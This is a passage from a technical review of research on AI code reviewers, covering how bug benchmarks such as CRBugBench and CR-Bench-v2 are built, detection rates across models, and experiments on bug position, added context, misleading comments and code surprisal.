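The experiment showed no significant distraction from other types of bug. Across both changes, 63% of developers who saw a comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of those who saw none. The experiment was too small to rule out a real loss, but readers who used scenarios in the earlier requirements experiment showed no such loss either.

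## Tests of AI reviewers on known defects

Tests of AI reviewers can cover hundreds of changes because software can run and score the reviews, whereas experiments on human reviewers tend to be small because every review takes someone's time. Most tests of AI reviewers use bugs that real projects have already found and fixed, and measure how many of them the reviewer catches in the code as its author first submitted it.

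### How researchers build a test

Each task in CRBugBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, starts from a confirmed bug. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large repositories at one company. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug got through review and was reported and fixed later.

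Next, the researchers need the change that introduced the bug. If a reviewer caught the bug, that change is the pull request under review. If the bug surfaced later, they work backwards from the fix. Git, which most projects use to store their history, has a command called `git blame` that shows which commit (a saved set of changes) last touched each line. The researchers run it on the lines that the fix deleted or modified, and treat the commits it returns as the likely sources of the bug. This method dates from 2005 and is called SZZ, after its inventors' initials.

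The researchers then delete all history after that change from the agent's copy of the repository, because that history would reveal the fix. The agent reviews the change without a hint, and a judge compares its findings with a description of the known bug. The judge is usually another language model, because two correct descriptions of the same bug may share few words. CRBugBench uses three models as judges and takes the majority verdict.

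### Where errors enter

Blame often picks the wrong change. In the earlier login example, a pull request edited `sessions.py` and broke a function in `admin.py`. Developers could fix this in several ways, and the result of blame depends on which they choose:

- They change `sessions.get(token)` back to `sessions[token]`. Blame finds the pull request that caused the bug.
- They rewrite `is_logged_in` in `admin.py` to check for `None`. Blame finds the commit that created that function, which worked correctly at the time.
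- They add a line to `admin.py` that checks for `None` and leave the rest alone. The fix deletes nothing, so blame has nothing to trace.

Linux kernel developers record which commit caused each bug, so researchers can use these records to test how well blame finds those commits. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) measured the original blame-based method's precision at 0.49 and its recall at 0.60. An agent that also searched the history reached a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.76. In *AgentSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that 17% of Linux fixes delete or modify no lines, and that in another 7% the change that caused the bug is in a different file from the fix. Blame therefore cannot trace nearly a quarter of these bugs. Many of them are probably omission or non-local defects, so benchmarks that rely on blame may contain too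 few of the bugs that are hardest to see in a diff.

Researchers can check what blame returns. For CRBugBench, a model examined 1,168 pairs of a fix and the change blamed for the bug, and rejected 432. The CRBugBench team also examined 40 of the selected bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real bugs a reviewer could have detected. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, a separate team, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), confirmed most of their security bugs by running an attack on the code before and after the suspect change.

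Filters that remove bad tasks from a benchmark can also remove hard ones. For each project, CRBugBench considered only the 12 later-reported bugs that blame traced most clearly to a single pull request. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started with 500 GitHub bug reports with known fixes. It dropped those that a model classified as undetectable in review and those whose faulty lines did not come from exactly one pull request, leaving 174.

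A third benchmark, MCR-Bench, covers reviews that went through several rounds of comments and revisions. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, had a model list the defects in each pull request three times, and kept only those where all three lists agreed. They also excluded pull requests that later turned out to have introduced bugs. MCR-Bench therefore contains only defects that a human reviewer raised, so it cannot show whether AI reviewers find defects that human reviewers miss.

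The judges are fairly reliable at deciding whether a finding matches a known bug. CRBugBench's judges agreed closely with human labels on 40 reviews, and *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. Judges do worse when they also have to decide whether other comments are useful. On 60 comments, one of CR-Bench-v2's judges matched the majority of three developers 72% of the time, although the developers agreed with one another only 48% to 75% of the time. Under the simpler scoring rule in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a finding can earn credit for being in the right place even if it does not identify the error.

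All these tests measure recall better than precision, because nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real pull request. A reviewer can therefore score high recall while raising many false alarms that go unmeasured. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve models reviewed matched correct and buggy hardware designs. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

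### How many bugs agents find

The table shows how often an agent's first five findings included the known bug, for some of the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested on the open-source tasks.

| Model | Bugs found before merge | Bugs found after merge | Average | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 72% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58% | 2.8 |
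| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 48% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44% | 3.1 |

The best result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, released five months later. Part of this gain comes from Opus 5 posting nearly three times as many findings, which gives it more chances to include the known bug. If only the first finding counts, the result rises from about 36% to 42%. The benchmark does not measure how many of the extra findings are wrong.

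Every model did worse on bugs reported after the merge than on bugs taken from review comments. Human reviewers had missed the bugs reported later, so AI and human reviewers seem to find some of the same bugs hard. The two sets of bugs may also differ in other ways, since they come from different sources. Still, Opus 5 caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which suggests that it would add a good deal to human review.

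On the company's code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff. Adjusting for this closed only a fifth of the gap. The company's repositories are also much larger, averaging over 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000, and depend more on knowledge not written in the code. Models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, including the later fixes, in training. They cannot have seen the company's private code, so the lower scores may be a better guide to how agents perform on unfamiliar software.

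### What predicts a miss

Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a task relates to detection, holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios, which are hard to read directly, so the last column below shows how each would change the chance of finding a bug that agents otherwise find half the time.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Detection rate, starting from 50% |
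|---|---|---|
| Bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 | 72% |
| Bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
| Pull request mixes more kinds of change | 0.80 | 44% |
| Diff is larger (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 37% |
| Pull request fixes a bug, compared with adding a feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| Bug affects usability, compared with function | 0.45 | 31% |

The programming language and the size of the repository made no significant difference.

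The result for bug-fixing pull requests is the most surprising. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it might break. If so, the stated purpose of a change would influence what the agent checks. Another explanation may be that projects fix bugs mostly in their more difficult code, where new bugs are also harder to find.

The same analysis suggests that human reviewers are better than agents at finding maintainability problems and worse at finding severe bugs. This comparison is less reliable, because a bug counts as missed by humans only if someone later reported it. People are more likely to run into and report severe bugs than minor ones, so the bugs that humans "missed" would tend to be severe even if reviewers were equally good at finding both kinds.

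### How agents spend their turns

Agents usually begin by looking at the change and the project's history. Across the whole review, they spend 39% of their turns reading files, 36% searching or listing them, and only 8% running code. Running code can settle questions that reading leaves open. On a task from GitExtensions, a graphical interface for Git, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built a small test that proved a required file was missing from the finished program. Opus 5's reviews are also longer, with a median of 35 turns compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

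Agents nearly always open the file with the bug, and in 80.2% of runs they post a finding about that file, but they identify the bug only a little over half the time.

Some of these misses come from trusting the code or its author. Besides the Selenium task mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues describe a miss in the search engine Elasticsearch. Opus 5 read the line containing the bug but treated it as an example of correct code instead of testing it, and concentrated on checking other parts of the same file.

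MCR-Bench gives a rough idea of how common such errors are, though it uses older models. Zheng and colleagues attribute 6.5% of missed defects to believing a developer's claims without checking the code, 15.2% to assuming that a partial fix had solved the whole problem, and 23.4% to failing to follow the effects of a change into other files.

### Different prompts and extra agents

In CRBugBench's standard review prompt, the agent is told to report only important findings. Yang and colleagues also tried telling it to be comprehensive and then rank its findings. With this second prompt, the share of bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 found within its first five findings rose by 5.8 percentage points, and its cost rose by 10%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose by 5.3 points.

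GPT-5.6 Sol probably didn't gain by reading more code, because it processed about a quarter less input with the new prompt than with the standard one, even though the researchers describe the new prompt as a nudge to explore. It may have reported bugs that it noticed but left out under the standard prompt. A missing comment from an AI reviewer therefore doesn't prove that it failed to check the code. Opus 5, which already reported a lot, gained nothing on average within its first five findings.

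When five copies of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the same change and another agent combined their findings, detection rose by 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost. Three different models did no better than three copies of one model. This is somewhat surprising, since reviewers that miss different bugs should catch more together. However, the combining agent may have discarded some correct findings, so the result does not show that the different models found the same bugs.

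Dividing the work among sub-agents, each with its own line of enquiry, lowered detection by 3.7 points for bugs found before the merge and raised it by 6.0 points for those found after. Giving a single agent more time to reason can also help. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved from about 36% to 57% between its lowest and highest effort settings, at 23 times the cost.

### Why 33% and 72% can both be right

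In CR-Bench-v2, published in November 2026, the best systems found about 33% of the known bugs. The best result on CRBugBench a month earlier was more than twice as high, but the two benchmarks tested different models under different conditions.

The strongest models in CR-Bench-v2 were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The reviewers built on them saw the diff, title and description, but had no tools to open other files or run anything. Such a reviewer could have found the earlier login bug only by guessing that some other function relied on the error.

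The bugs also differ. People reported all of CR-Bench-v2's bugs after the merge, so the fairer comparison is with Opus 5's 64.2% on bugs of that kind. GPT-5-mini scored almost the same on later-reported bugs in both benchmarks, with 33.4% in CRBugBench, where it had tools, and at most 33.7% in CR-Bench-v2, where it did not. This suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from newer models. It does not show that tools don't help, because the tasks and judges were different and CRBugBench's bugs may be harder.

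The 33% figure therefore comes from older models reading diffs, and current agents can do much better. Newer models have come out since Opus 5, so 72% is unlikely to be the limit either.

CR-Bench-v2 tested whether a reviewer does better if it criticises and revises its own work. This self-reflection raised recall for all four models, according to all three judges. On average, recall rose 10 points for GPT-5-mini, from 23.4% to 33.7%, and 4 points for GPT-5.2, though the GPT-5.2 gain was not statistically significant. Some of the gain may come from the self-reflecting reviewers' first prompt, which gave more detailed instructions about what to look for.

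*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026), the first version of the benchmark, concluded that self-reflection finds more bugs but also leads to more useless comments. The November version did not find this trade-off, because the share of useful comments also rose with self-reflection for every model.

Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A comment could count as useful if it suggested a better style or pointed out some other problem. The 78% is a very rough figure, because the judges were told to reject a comment only if it was really unhelpful, and the share of Gemini's comments they rated useful ranged from 58% to 98%. A team that judged the tool by whether its comments seemed sensible could easily overlook how many bugs it missed.

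### Whether agents find severe defects more often

All three benchmarks provide some evidence that AI reviewers are better at finding the most harmful defects, as we would expect if scrutiny follows risk. In CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5.2 with self-reflection found 45.8% of the 56 high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the 105 medium-severity ones, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02, calculated from the group sizes). GPT-5-mini showed a similar gap, but the two weaker models showed no clear difference with self-reflection.

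In MCR-Bench, the trend is weaker:

| Severity | Share of defects | Found, average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| Minor | 24.5% | 40.4% |
| Normal | 29.7% | 45.1% |
| Major | 20.2% | 51.6% |
| Blocker | 2.3% | 42.2% |
| Critical | 0.9% | 52.3% |

"Blocker" defects break the trend, perhaps because of how the label is defined. It means that a defect stops development or testing until someone fixes it, not that it greatly harms users. Blocker and critical defects are also rare, so their figures are less certain than the others.

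These results are evidence that AI reviewers do not ignore risk altogether, but severe defects may also be easier to see. A crash often has a recognisable cause, such as a missing check for an empty value, whereas a slightly wrong result can look correct to anyone who does not know what the program should return. Zheng and colleagues inspected a sample of cases and found that severe defects usually left clearer signs in the code and the discussion. The models in MCR-Bench could read human reviewers' earlier comments, in which the reviewers may have said more about the severe defects.

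The differences between types of defect also suggest that visibility matters. On average, the models in MCR-Bench found 55.8% of missing or inadequate checks for errors, but only 41.9% of security and privacy defects. Security defects are often among the most harmful, so a reviewer that looked hardest for harmful defects should do well on them. But security and privacy defects made up only 0.6% of the defects, so this comparison is weak.

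CRBugBench provides better evidence, because its regression still shows a link between severity and detection after controlling for whether the bug is visible in the diff. This rules out only the simplest version of the objection, since one bug in the diff can be much more obvious than another.

The instructions may also explain part of the result. CRBugBench's standard prompt is to report important findings, and agents rank them by severity, so an agent could notice severe and minor bugs equally often but report mainly the severe ones. CR-Bench-v2's self-reflection prompt includes instructions to look for crashes and security holes, which count as high severity. If the link with severity became much weaker under CRBugBench's comprehensive prompt, that would suggest the link comes mainly from selective reporting.

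Risk depends on the likelihood of a defect as well as its severity. Every change in these benchmarks contains a known defect, so they cannot show whether agents look more closely at code that is more likely to be faulty.

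## Experiments that move a bug or add surrounding code

Agents in CRBugBench found fewer bugs in larger diffs, even after the researchers controlled for several other features of each task. But larger diffs may also contain subtler bugs, and a regression cannot fully correct for that difference. Experiments can avoid this problem by keeping the bug the same and changing only its position or the amount of text around it.

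### Why moving the bug helps

An experimenter could put the earlier function, which averages a product's ratings but divides by the wrong count, at the top of a file of forty functions and ask a model to review the file, then move the function to the bottom and ask again. The program behaves the same either way, because the order of function definitions rarely matters in Python. If the model finds the bug more often in the first version over many trials, position must be the reason. Fregnan and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped the first and last files for human reviewers.

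A benchmark of real bugs cannot separate the effect of a bug's position from the effect of file length in this way. A bug 20,000 characters into a file can only occur in a file longer than that, and long files may differ from short ones in many other ways.

*Bug In the Code Stack* (2024) describes a simple version of the experiment, which places a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, at five depths in 500 to 16,000 tokens of Python. Trying to run the program would expose such an error, so experiments with bugs that don't stop the program from starting are more relevant to code review.

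### Faulty methods first or last

In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied fault localisation, which means finding the code that caused a known failure. They gave a model a failing test, the chain of calls that led to the failure, and a list of the methods (functions) that the test had run, and asked it to rank the ten most suspicious methods. The table shows how GPT-4o mini did on 501 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, when the researchers changed only the order of the list.

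| Order of the methods | Faulty method ranked first | Faulty method in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty first | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Partly shuffled | 26.1% | 38.6% |
| Random | about 21% | about 33% |
| Reversed, faulty last | 19.4% | 26.3% |

The share of Python bugs ranked first fell from about 33% to 2.6%. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern. Memorisation of the bugs doesn't seem to explain the effect, because a large gap remained after the researchers renamed the methods.

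Most of the loss in the Java results occurs as soon as some faulty methods are no longer at the top of the list. Random order is only about two points better than putting the faulty methods last, so this looks more like an advantage for the first position than neglect of the end.

The task may create some of that advantage, because a model asked for a ranked list might sometimes keep the order it was given. Suppose GPT-4o mini did this 38% of the time and, in the remaining cases, ranked the faulty method first 31% of the time regardless of its position. It would then score 57% with faulty methods first, 19% with them last and slightly more than 19% in random order, which is close to the actual results. The experiment doesn't show that the model copied the order. But a reviewer reading a diff has no ranking to copy, so the 38-point gap may overstate the effect in code review.

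The gap was nearly as large in the shortest quarter of prompts, which averaged six methods, although Rafi and colleagues had suspected that long prompts made the bias worse. In these short prompts, the result was 79.0% with faulty methods first and 44.0% with them last. The researchers then split each list into groups of ten and had the model rank one group at a time, carrying its earlier ranking forward. This almost closed the gap, to 43.3% against 42.1%, and they conclude that smaller contexts reduce the bias.

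These two results are hard to reconcile. A list of six methods already fits in one group, so splitting should not affect it. Before splitting, the shortest prompts alone had a gap of about 55 bugs, but after splitting, the gap across all 501 bugs was six. Unless the short lists behaved differently the second time, the model must have found more bugs in the longer lists when the faulty method came last. This could happen because the final group shows the code of new methods but, in the researchers' example prompt, only the names of earlier ones. Splitting may therefore have left two opposing biases that largely cancel out.

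### Vulnerable lines in longer files

In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) moved 15 real security bugs through files of different sizes. Five were SQL injections, five were cross-site scripting bugs (which let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser) and five were path traversals (which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder).

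The researchers put each vulnerable passage in a block of about 500 characters. They moved this block in 500-character steps through files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters, and filled the rest with other code from the same file or project. They told six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, which type of bug to look for. Each model had to answer whether the file contained that type of bug and copy out the faulty line.

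Models detected bugs less often as files grew and as the bug moved towards the end, and position mattered more than size. The lines they wrongly picked were spread fairly evenly through files of the two smaller sizes, but clustered near the start in the two larger sizes. The researchers call this "lost in the end", in contrast to "lost in the middle", an earlier finding that models use the beginning and end of a long text better than its middle.

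Sovrano and colleagues suggest that models may have learned where bugs usually are, since most of the real vulnerabilities they collected were in the first 10,000 characters of a file. The models may instead have read the whole file but named the first suspicious line. When the real bug is later in the file, more harmless lines that resemble it come before it. A reviewer that can post several comments could report both the harmless line and the real bug.

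The researchers also split 794 real vulnerable files into pieces and had the models check each piece separately. With the best piece size for each model and bug type, recall rose by an average of 37% in relative terms, but the models also raised more false alarms. Some of this gain may come from extra guesses, because a model gave one answer per piece instead of one per file.

### A study that found no position effect

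Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models C, C++ and Java functions, half of them vulnerable, and plotted recall against where the faulty lines fell in the function. They found no pattern and conclude in *SoK*, a review of security research on AI and code, that models analyse code "uniformly, without positional bias".

This conclusion is too strong, because the models seem to have flagged most functions whether or not they were vulnerable. Wu and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall. When half the functions are vulnerable, a program that always answers "vulnerable" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The models' average F1 was 0.65 in C, 0.66 in C++ and 0.68 in Java. These scores and the reported recall of 0.79 to 0.91 for common types of bug imply that the models also flagged roughly three-quarters of the clean functions. The experiment can't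 detect a position effect in a model that flags nearly everything. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) makes a similar objection in its title.

The same problem affects another of their findings, that models did better on longer functions. If models flag longer functions more often, F1 can rise towards 0.67 without the models getting better at telling vulnerable functions from clean ones. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) shows that length alone can affect the ratings of at least some detectors. In its experiment, four small models trained to detect vulnerabilities rated pairs of functions from before and after a fix. They rated the vulnerable version as more suspicious in only 12% to 28% of pairs. After the researchers padded that version with unrelated comments until it was the longer one, the share rose to between 59% and 91%.

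Length could explain only part of the disagreement over position. Most functions are much shorter than the 16,000-character files in which Sovrano and colleagues saw wrong answers cluster near the start, but Rafi and colleagues found a large gap even with only six methods.

Newer models may also be less biased. Wu and colleagues tested models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out after those in the other two studies. They also tested a version of GPT-4o, as Sovrano and colleagues did, but they averaged the position results over all six models, so the two studies' GPT-4o results can't be compared directly.

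The difference in task is the explanation that best fits all three results. In the studies by Rafi and Sovrano, the model had to rank pieces of code or name a single line, so other code could displace the faulty code. Wu and colleagues asked only whether the function was vulnerable, so a model could answer correctly for the wrong reason. Code review is somewhere in between, since a reviewer can post several comments but usually has to be selective. A good test would give the same models the same bugs in the same long files and ask in turn for a yes or no, a single line, and a full list of problems.

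### More context, lower scores

Other experiments leave the bug where it is and add information that ought to help. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests with comments from human reviewers and tested eight models on 100 of them. Each model reviewed every change three times:

- with the diff and a short summary of the changes, in about 2,000 tokens;
- with related code added, in about 2,200 tokens;
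- with outlines of the tests added as well, in about 2,500 tokens.

With the diff alone, the models raised between 21% and 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. All eight scored lower overall with the most context than with the least. Kumar states that every model got worse at each step, but the two Mistral models improved slightly at the last one.

The table shows the scores of two models according to where a reviewer would have to look to see the issue.

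| Where the issue is visible | Model | Diff only | Related code added | Tests added too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Changed lines | DeepSeek V3 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Unchanged code in the same file | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Unchanged code in the same file | DeepSeek V3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Other files | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
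| Other files | DeepSeek V3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The largest drop was for issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, even though the added code should have made those issues easier to find. Kumar attributes this to "attention dilution". Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so each part of a prompt may get a smaller share when the prompt contains more text. Kumar inferred this from the scores and did not measure the weights.

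The idea that extra text takes up attention is a weak explanation for the drop for these issues, which came with only about 200 extra tokens, a 10% increase. Kumar agrees that length alone cannot account for it. If the extra text did harm by taking up attention, the same amount of irrelevant text should do similar harm, but the experiment did not test this.

The lower scores could also have other causes. The score combines recall with precision and several other measures, and deducts points for false statements and repetition, so a halved score doesn't mean the model found half as many issues. A model given more code may report valid problems that the human reviewers never mentioned, which can lower its precision. The prompt asked for only four to six issues, so these findings may have replaced ones that would have earned credit.

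Part of the diff may have been missing too. Kumar's software drops whole files that don't fit its token limit. When it includes tests, it aims to give the diff 40% of the space, or about 1,000 tokens, while the median pull request in the full collection adds 158 lines. This could explain some of the loss at the third level. It is a less convincing explanation for the loss at the second level, where scores for issues in the changed lines hardly moved.

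Some evidence suggests that reporting one issue can keep a model from reporting another. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) describes an experiment that added neighbouring code and similar past changes to the prompt. The extra context raised the score by 3.76 percentage points when the model could list every issue, but by only 1.16 points when it had to report one main issue. These gains also show that more context doesn't always make reviews worse.

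The relevance of the added text probably matters as well. *AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant code from automatic retrieval as a significant cause of wrong review comments. But even related code doesn't reliably help. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested whether models detect more vulnerabilities in a function when they also see the functions connected to it. The models generally did best with the function alone. In one set of 12 comparisons, three differences were statistically significant, and all three favoured less context.

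### Newer models and agents

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Rafi's or Sovrano's experiments using 2026 models, or using agents that choose which files to open, so it is unknown whether the position effect in code has shrunk.

Order still affects recent models' accuracy in other tasks. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports an October experiment in which models processed many items in one prompt. Every tested model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders. The researchers deliberately grouped items with the same label, so ordinary prompts may show smaller differences. Over half of the models did worst when items with the most common label were grouped in the middle, so "lost in the end" may not describe newer models even if they have a position bias.

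*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test that is closer to code review. Models compared an original machine-learning study design with a version that had a planted flaw, and had to choose the original. They often chose correctly when the designs were shown in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. The correct choices were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, and the order affected whether a model acted on a flaw it could recognise.

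Agents also still do worse as the amount of code grows. *WitnessGym* (2026) measured how often coding agents could write a test that exposes a bug. It grouped 400 cases of one bug type, an inverted condition, by the length of the code involved in triggering the bug. The success rate of an agent using GPT-5.4 fell from 80% in the shortest group to 52% in the longest. But a longer path to the bug means more steps to work out as well as more text to read, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

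Yang and colleagues, who separately tested review agents on security bugs, found that every agent had lower recall on changes that touched more than five files. For two of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex Security, the difference could be due to chance. As is common in benchmarks, the large changes also came disproportionately from certain projects, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap.

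The effect of a bug's position is harder to test in an agent because the agent partly decides what it reads and in what order. *Antaeus* (2026) reports that agents searching whole repositories for vulnerabilities inspected only some of the functions, according to their own priorities. An agent could miss a bug at the end of a repository because it never opened the file. To separate this cause from the effect of position, an experimenter could shuffle the files in the diff and record when the agent opens the faulty file. If the agent misses the bug more often when its file comes last, even in runs where it opens that file, failing to open the file cannot fully explain the misses. Shuffling the files might also work as a remedy.

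## Experiments on cues, familiar code, missing code and multiple defects

A bug's position can change how easily a reviewer finds it without changing the harm it would do. The same can happen when a comment misleads the reader, the faulty line looks like common correct code, the fault is missing code, or a more obvious bug is nearby. Researchers have tested all of these on language models, though mostly in tasks simpler than code review.

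### Edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, tested whether models can still find a bug after harmless edits to the code around it. They took 1,307 Python and Java programs, each with a description of what it should do, and inserted simple faults one at a time, such as a loop that runs once too often or a plus sign changed to a minus. Ten models had to name the faulty line. Whenever a model succeeded, the researchers edited the program without changing what it does and asked the same model again. They made four kinds of edit:

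- adding dead code, which never runs;
- replacing comments with misleading ones;
- giving variables misleading names;
- changing the order of the functions (in Java only).

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a loop that stopped too early in a program for placing queens on a chessboard. After the researchers renamed a function and a variable and added a misleading comment, the model reported a harmless line elsewhere as the bug.

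Across all the edits, the models failed to find 78% of the faults they had found before. Adding dead code hurt their performance most. In a program that simulates a car, for example, the fault was in the code for vertical movement, but a model blamed a call inside an added debugging function that never ran.

The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the edits, because the procedure has no control in which a model tries the unchanged program twice. A model's answers can vary from run to run, and most of these models found fewer than half of the faults the first time. If a model finds a particular fault in three runs out of ten, and researchers repeat only its successful runs with the same program, the model will fail 70% of the time without any edit.

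Adding more edits gives better evidence, since chance variation should be about the same after one edit as after eight. In Python, the models still found 43% of the faults after one edit but only 29% after eight. In Java, the share fell from 16% to 9%. Some of this loss may come from miscounting, because the researchers scored answers by line number, and added lines make it harder to give the right number if the model has to count them itself.

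In the same study, 56% of the faults that the models found were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last. These are shares of the faults found, not detection rates, so they would mislead if more faults had been placed near the top. However, Haroon and colleagues chose locations at random from all four quarters, and they report that accuracy was lowest in the last quarter for every type of fault. This agrees with the "lost in the end" result for vulnerable lines, although miscounting is also more likely further down a file.

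When researchers reordered the functions in Java programs, the models missed 83% of the defects they had found earlier. The researchers take this as a sign that physical location matters. But the average loss in Java after a single edit was about 84%, so reordering was no worse than the average edit.

### Notes about the code

A pull request also includes text its author has written about the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested how much such text sways a model choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer to a programming task. They left both answers unchanged and told the model something favourable or distracting about the first. For example, one note described the first answer as a revision "edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as the original draft.

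The table shows how often two small models chose the first answer in code-generation tasks. The note described the first answer's tone as confident and constructive, and the second's as hesitant.

| Model | Note | Chose first answer when it was correct | Chose first answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Confident tone | 93% | 92% |
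| Qwen3-4B | None | 68% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Confident tone | 76% | 33% |

With the note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B nearly always chose the first answer, whether or not it was correct, but this model could barely tell the answers apart even without the note. The note moved the choices of Qwen3-4B, which could tell them apart, by only about nine percentage points. Presentation may therefore matter most when a model has little other basis for choosing. Zhao and colleagues also found that the notes usually had larger effects on harder tasks.

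A GPT model was more accurate but still sensitive to the notes. When the correct answer came first, a note calling it a refined version raised the model's accuracy from 80% to 89%, while a note calling it long and highly detailed lowered accuracy to 70%. The researchers tested this model only in that order, so the results don't show how often a favourable note would make it accept a wrong answer.

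Taking such a note into account is sometimes reasonable. If someone says they have revised the code for correctness, that is some evidence that it is better, whereas a confident tone is hardly evidence at all. The problem in code review is that the note comes from the person whose work is under review. The agents in CRBugBench that trusted a wrong comment had the same problem, although they could have tested the code.

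Models and developers also respond differently to presentation. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that in coding chats, models preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones. The note about length had the opposite effect on the GPT model, so being long may not have the same effect as being described as long. Order also mattered: GPT-5's scores imply that in about a quarter of comparisons between code edits, it either reversed its verdict when the edits swapped places or gave no usable verdict. These comparisons measure preference, though, and a model can prefer the wrong style without missing a bug.

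### Whether surprising lines are more often buggy

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$s(t_i) = -\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. Code that resembles the model's training data has low surprisal, so surprisal is a way to measure novelty in the sense of unfamiliarity.

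Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested whether buggy lines are more surprising to a language model than other lines. Their model was much simpler than current ones. It predicted each token using counts of short token sequences from the project's other files and from elsewhere in the same file. They scored each line by the average surprisal of its tokens. They collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects and treated the lines that each fix deleted or replaced as buggy.

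In fixes that removed at most two lines, the buggy lines were on average about 1.7 bits more surprising than other lines. Across all fixes of up to 30 lines, the difference was about 0.8 bits. If the surprise scores follow a bell curve, a random buggy line would be more surprising than a random other line about 65% of the time in the small fixes and 57% overall, compared with 50% by chance.

Surprise is a weak signal of a bug, and buggy lines are rare. The data contained 88,058 buggy lines and more than 58 million unchanged ones, so most of the surprising lines had nothing wrong with them. In one false alarm, a statement that used a logger scored high because it was new to the project.

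Ray and colleagues also tested surprisal as a guide to inspection. On a measure of how quickly bugs turn up, reading the most surprising lines first and stopping after 5% of the code scored only 17% better than reading lines at random. The researchers then compared each line only with lines of the same type, such as loops or declarations, and gave more weight to types that had often been buggy before. This method scored more than twice as high as random reading. Part of the improvement therefore came from the record of past bugs rather than from surprisal.

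Fixing a bug usually made the code less surprising in these data, but a 2022 test found a different result using two collections of bug fixes from which researchers had removed unrelated edits. Buggy lines were again often more surprising than others, but the fixed lines were on average just as surprising as the buggy ones. Bugs may be more common where a program does something unusual, in which case the correct code would look unusual too. Surprisal could then help a reviewer decide where to look, but not whether the code is wrong.

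Comparing two versions of the same code partly avoids this problem, because both occupy the same place in the program. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) reports that the change in a language model's average surprisal helped separate correct patches from wrong patches that passed the tests, and did so better than existing tools. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared the least probable token in the buggy and fixed versions of a piece of code. This measure favoured the fixed version even when only the buggy one was in the training data, yet the models often produced the buggy version when generating code. A model's probabilities can therefore indicate a bug even when the model reproduces that bug in its output.

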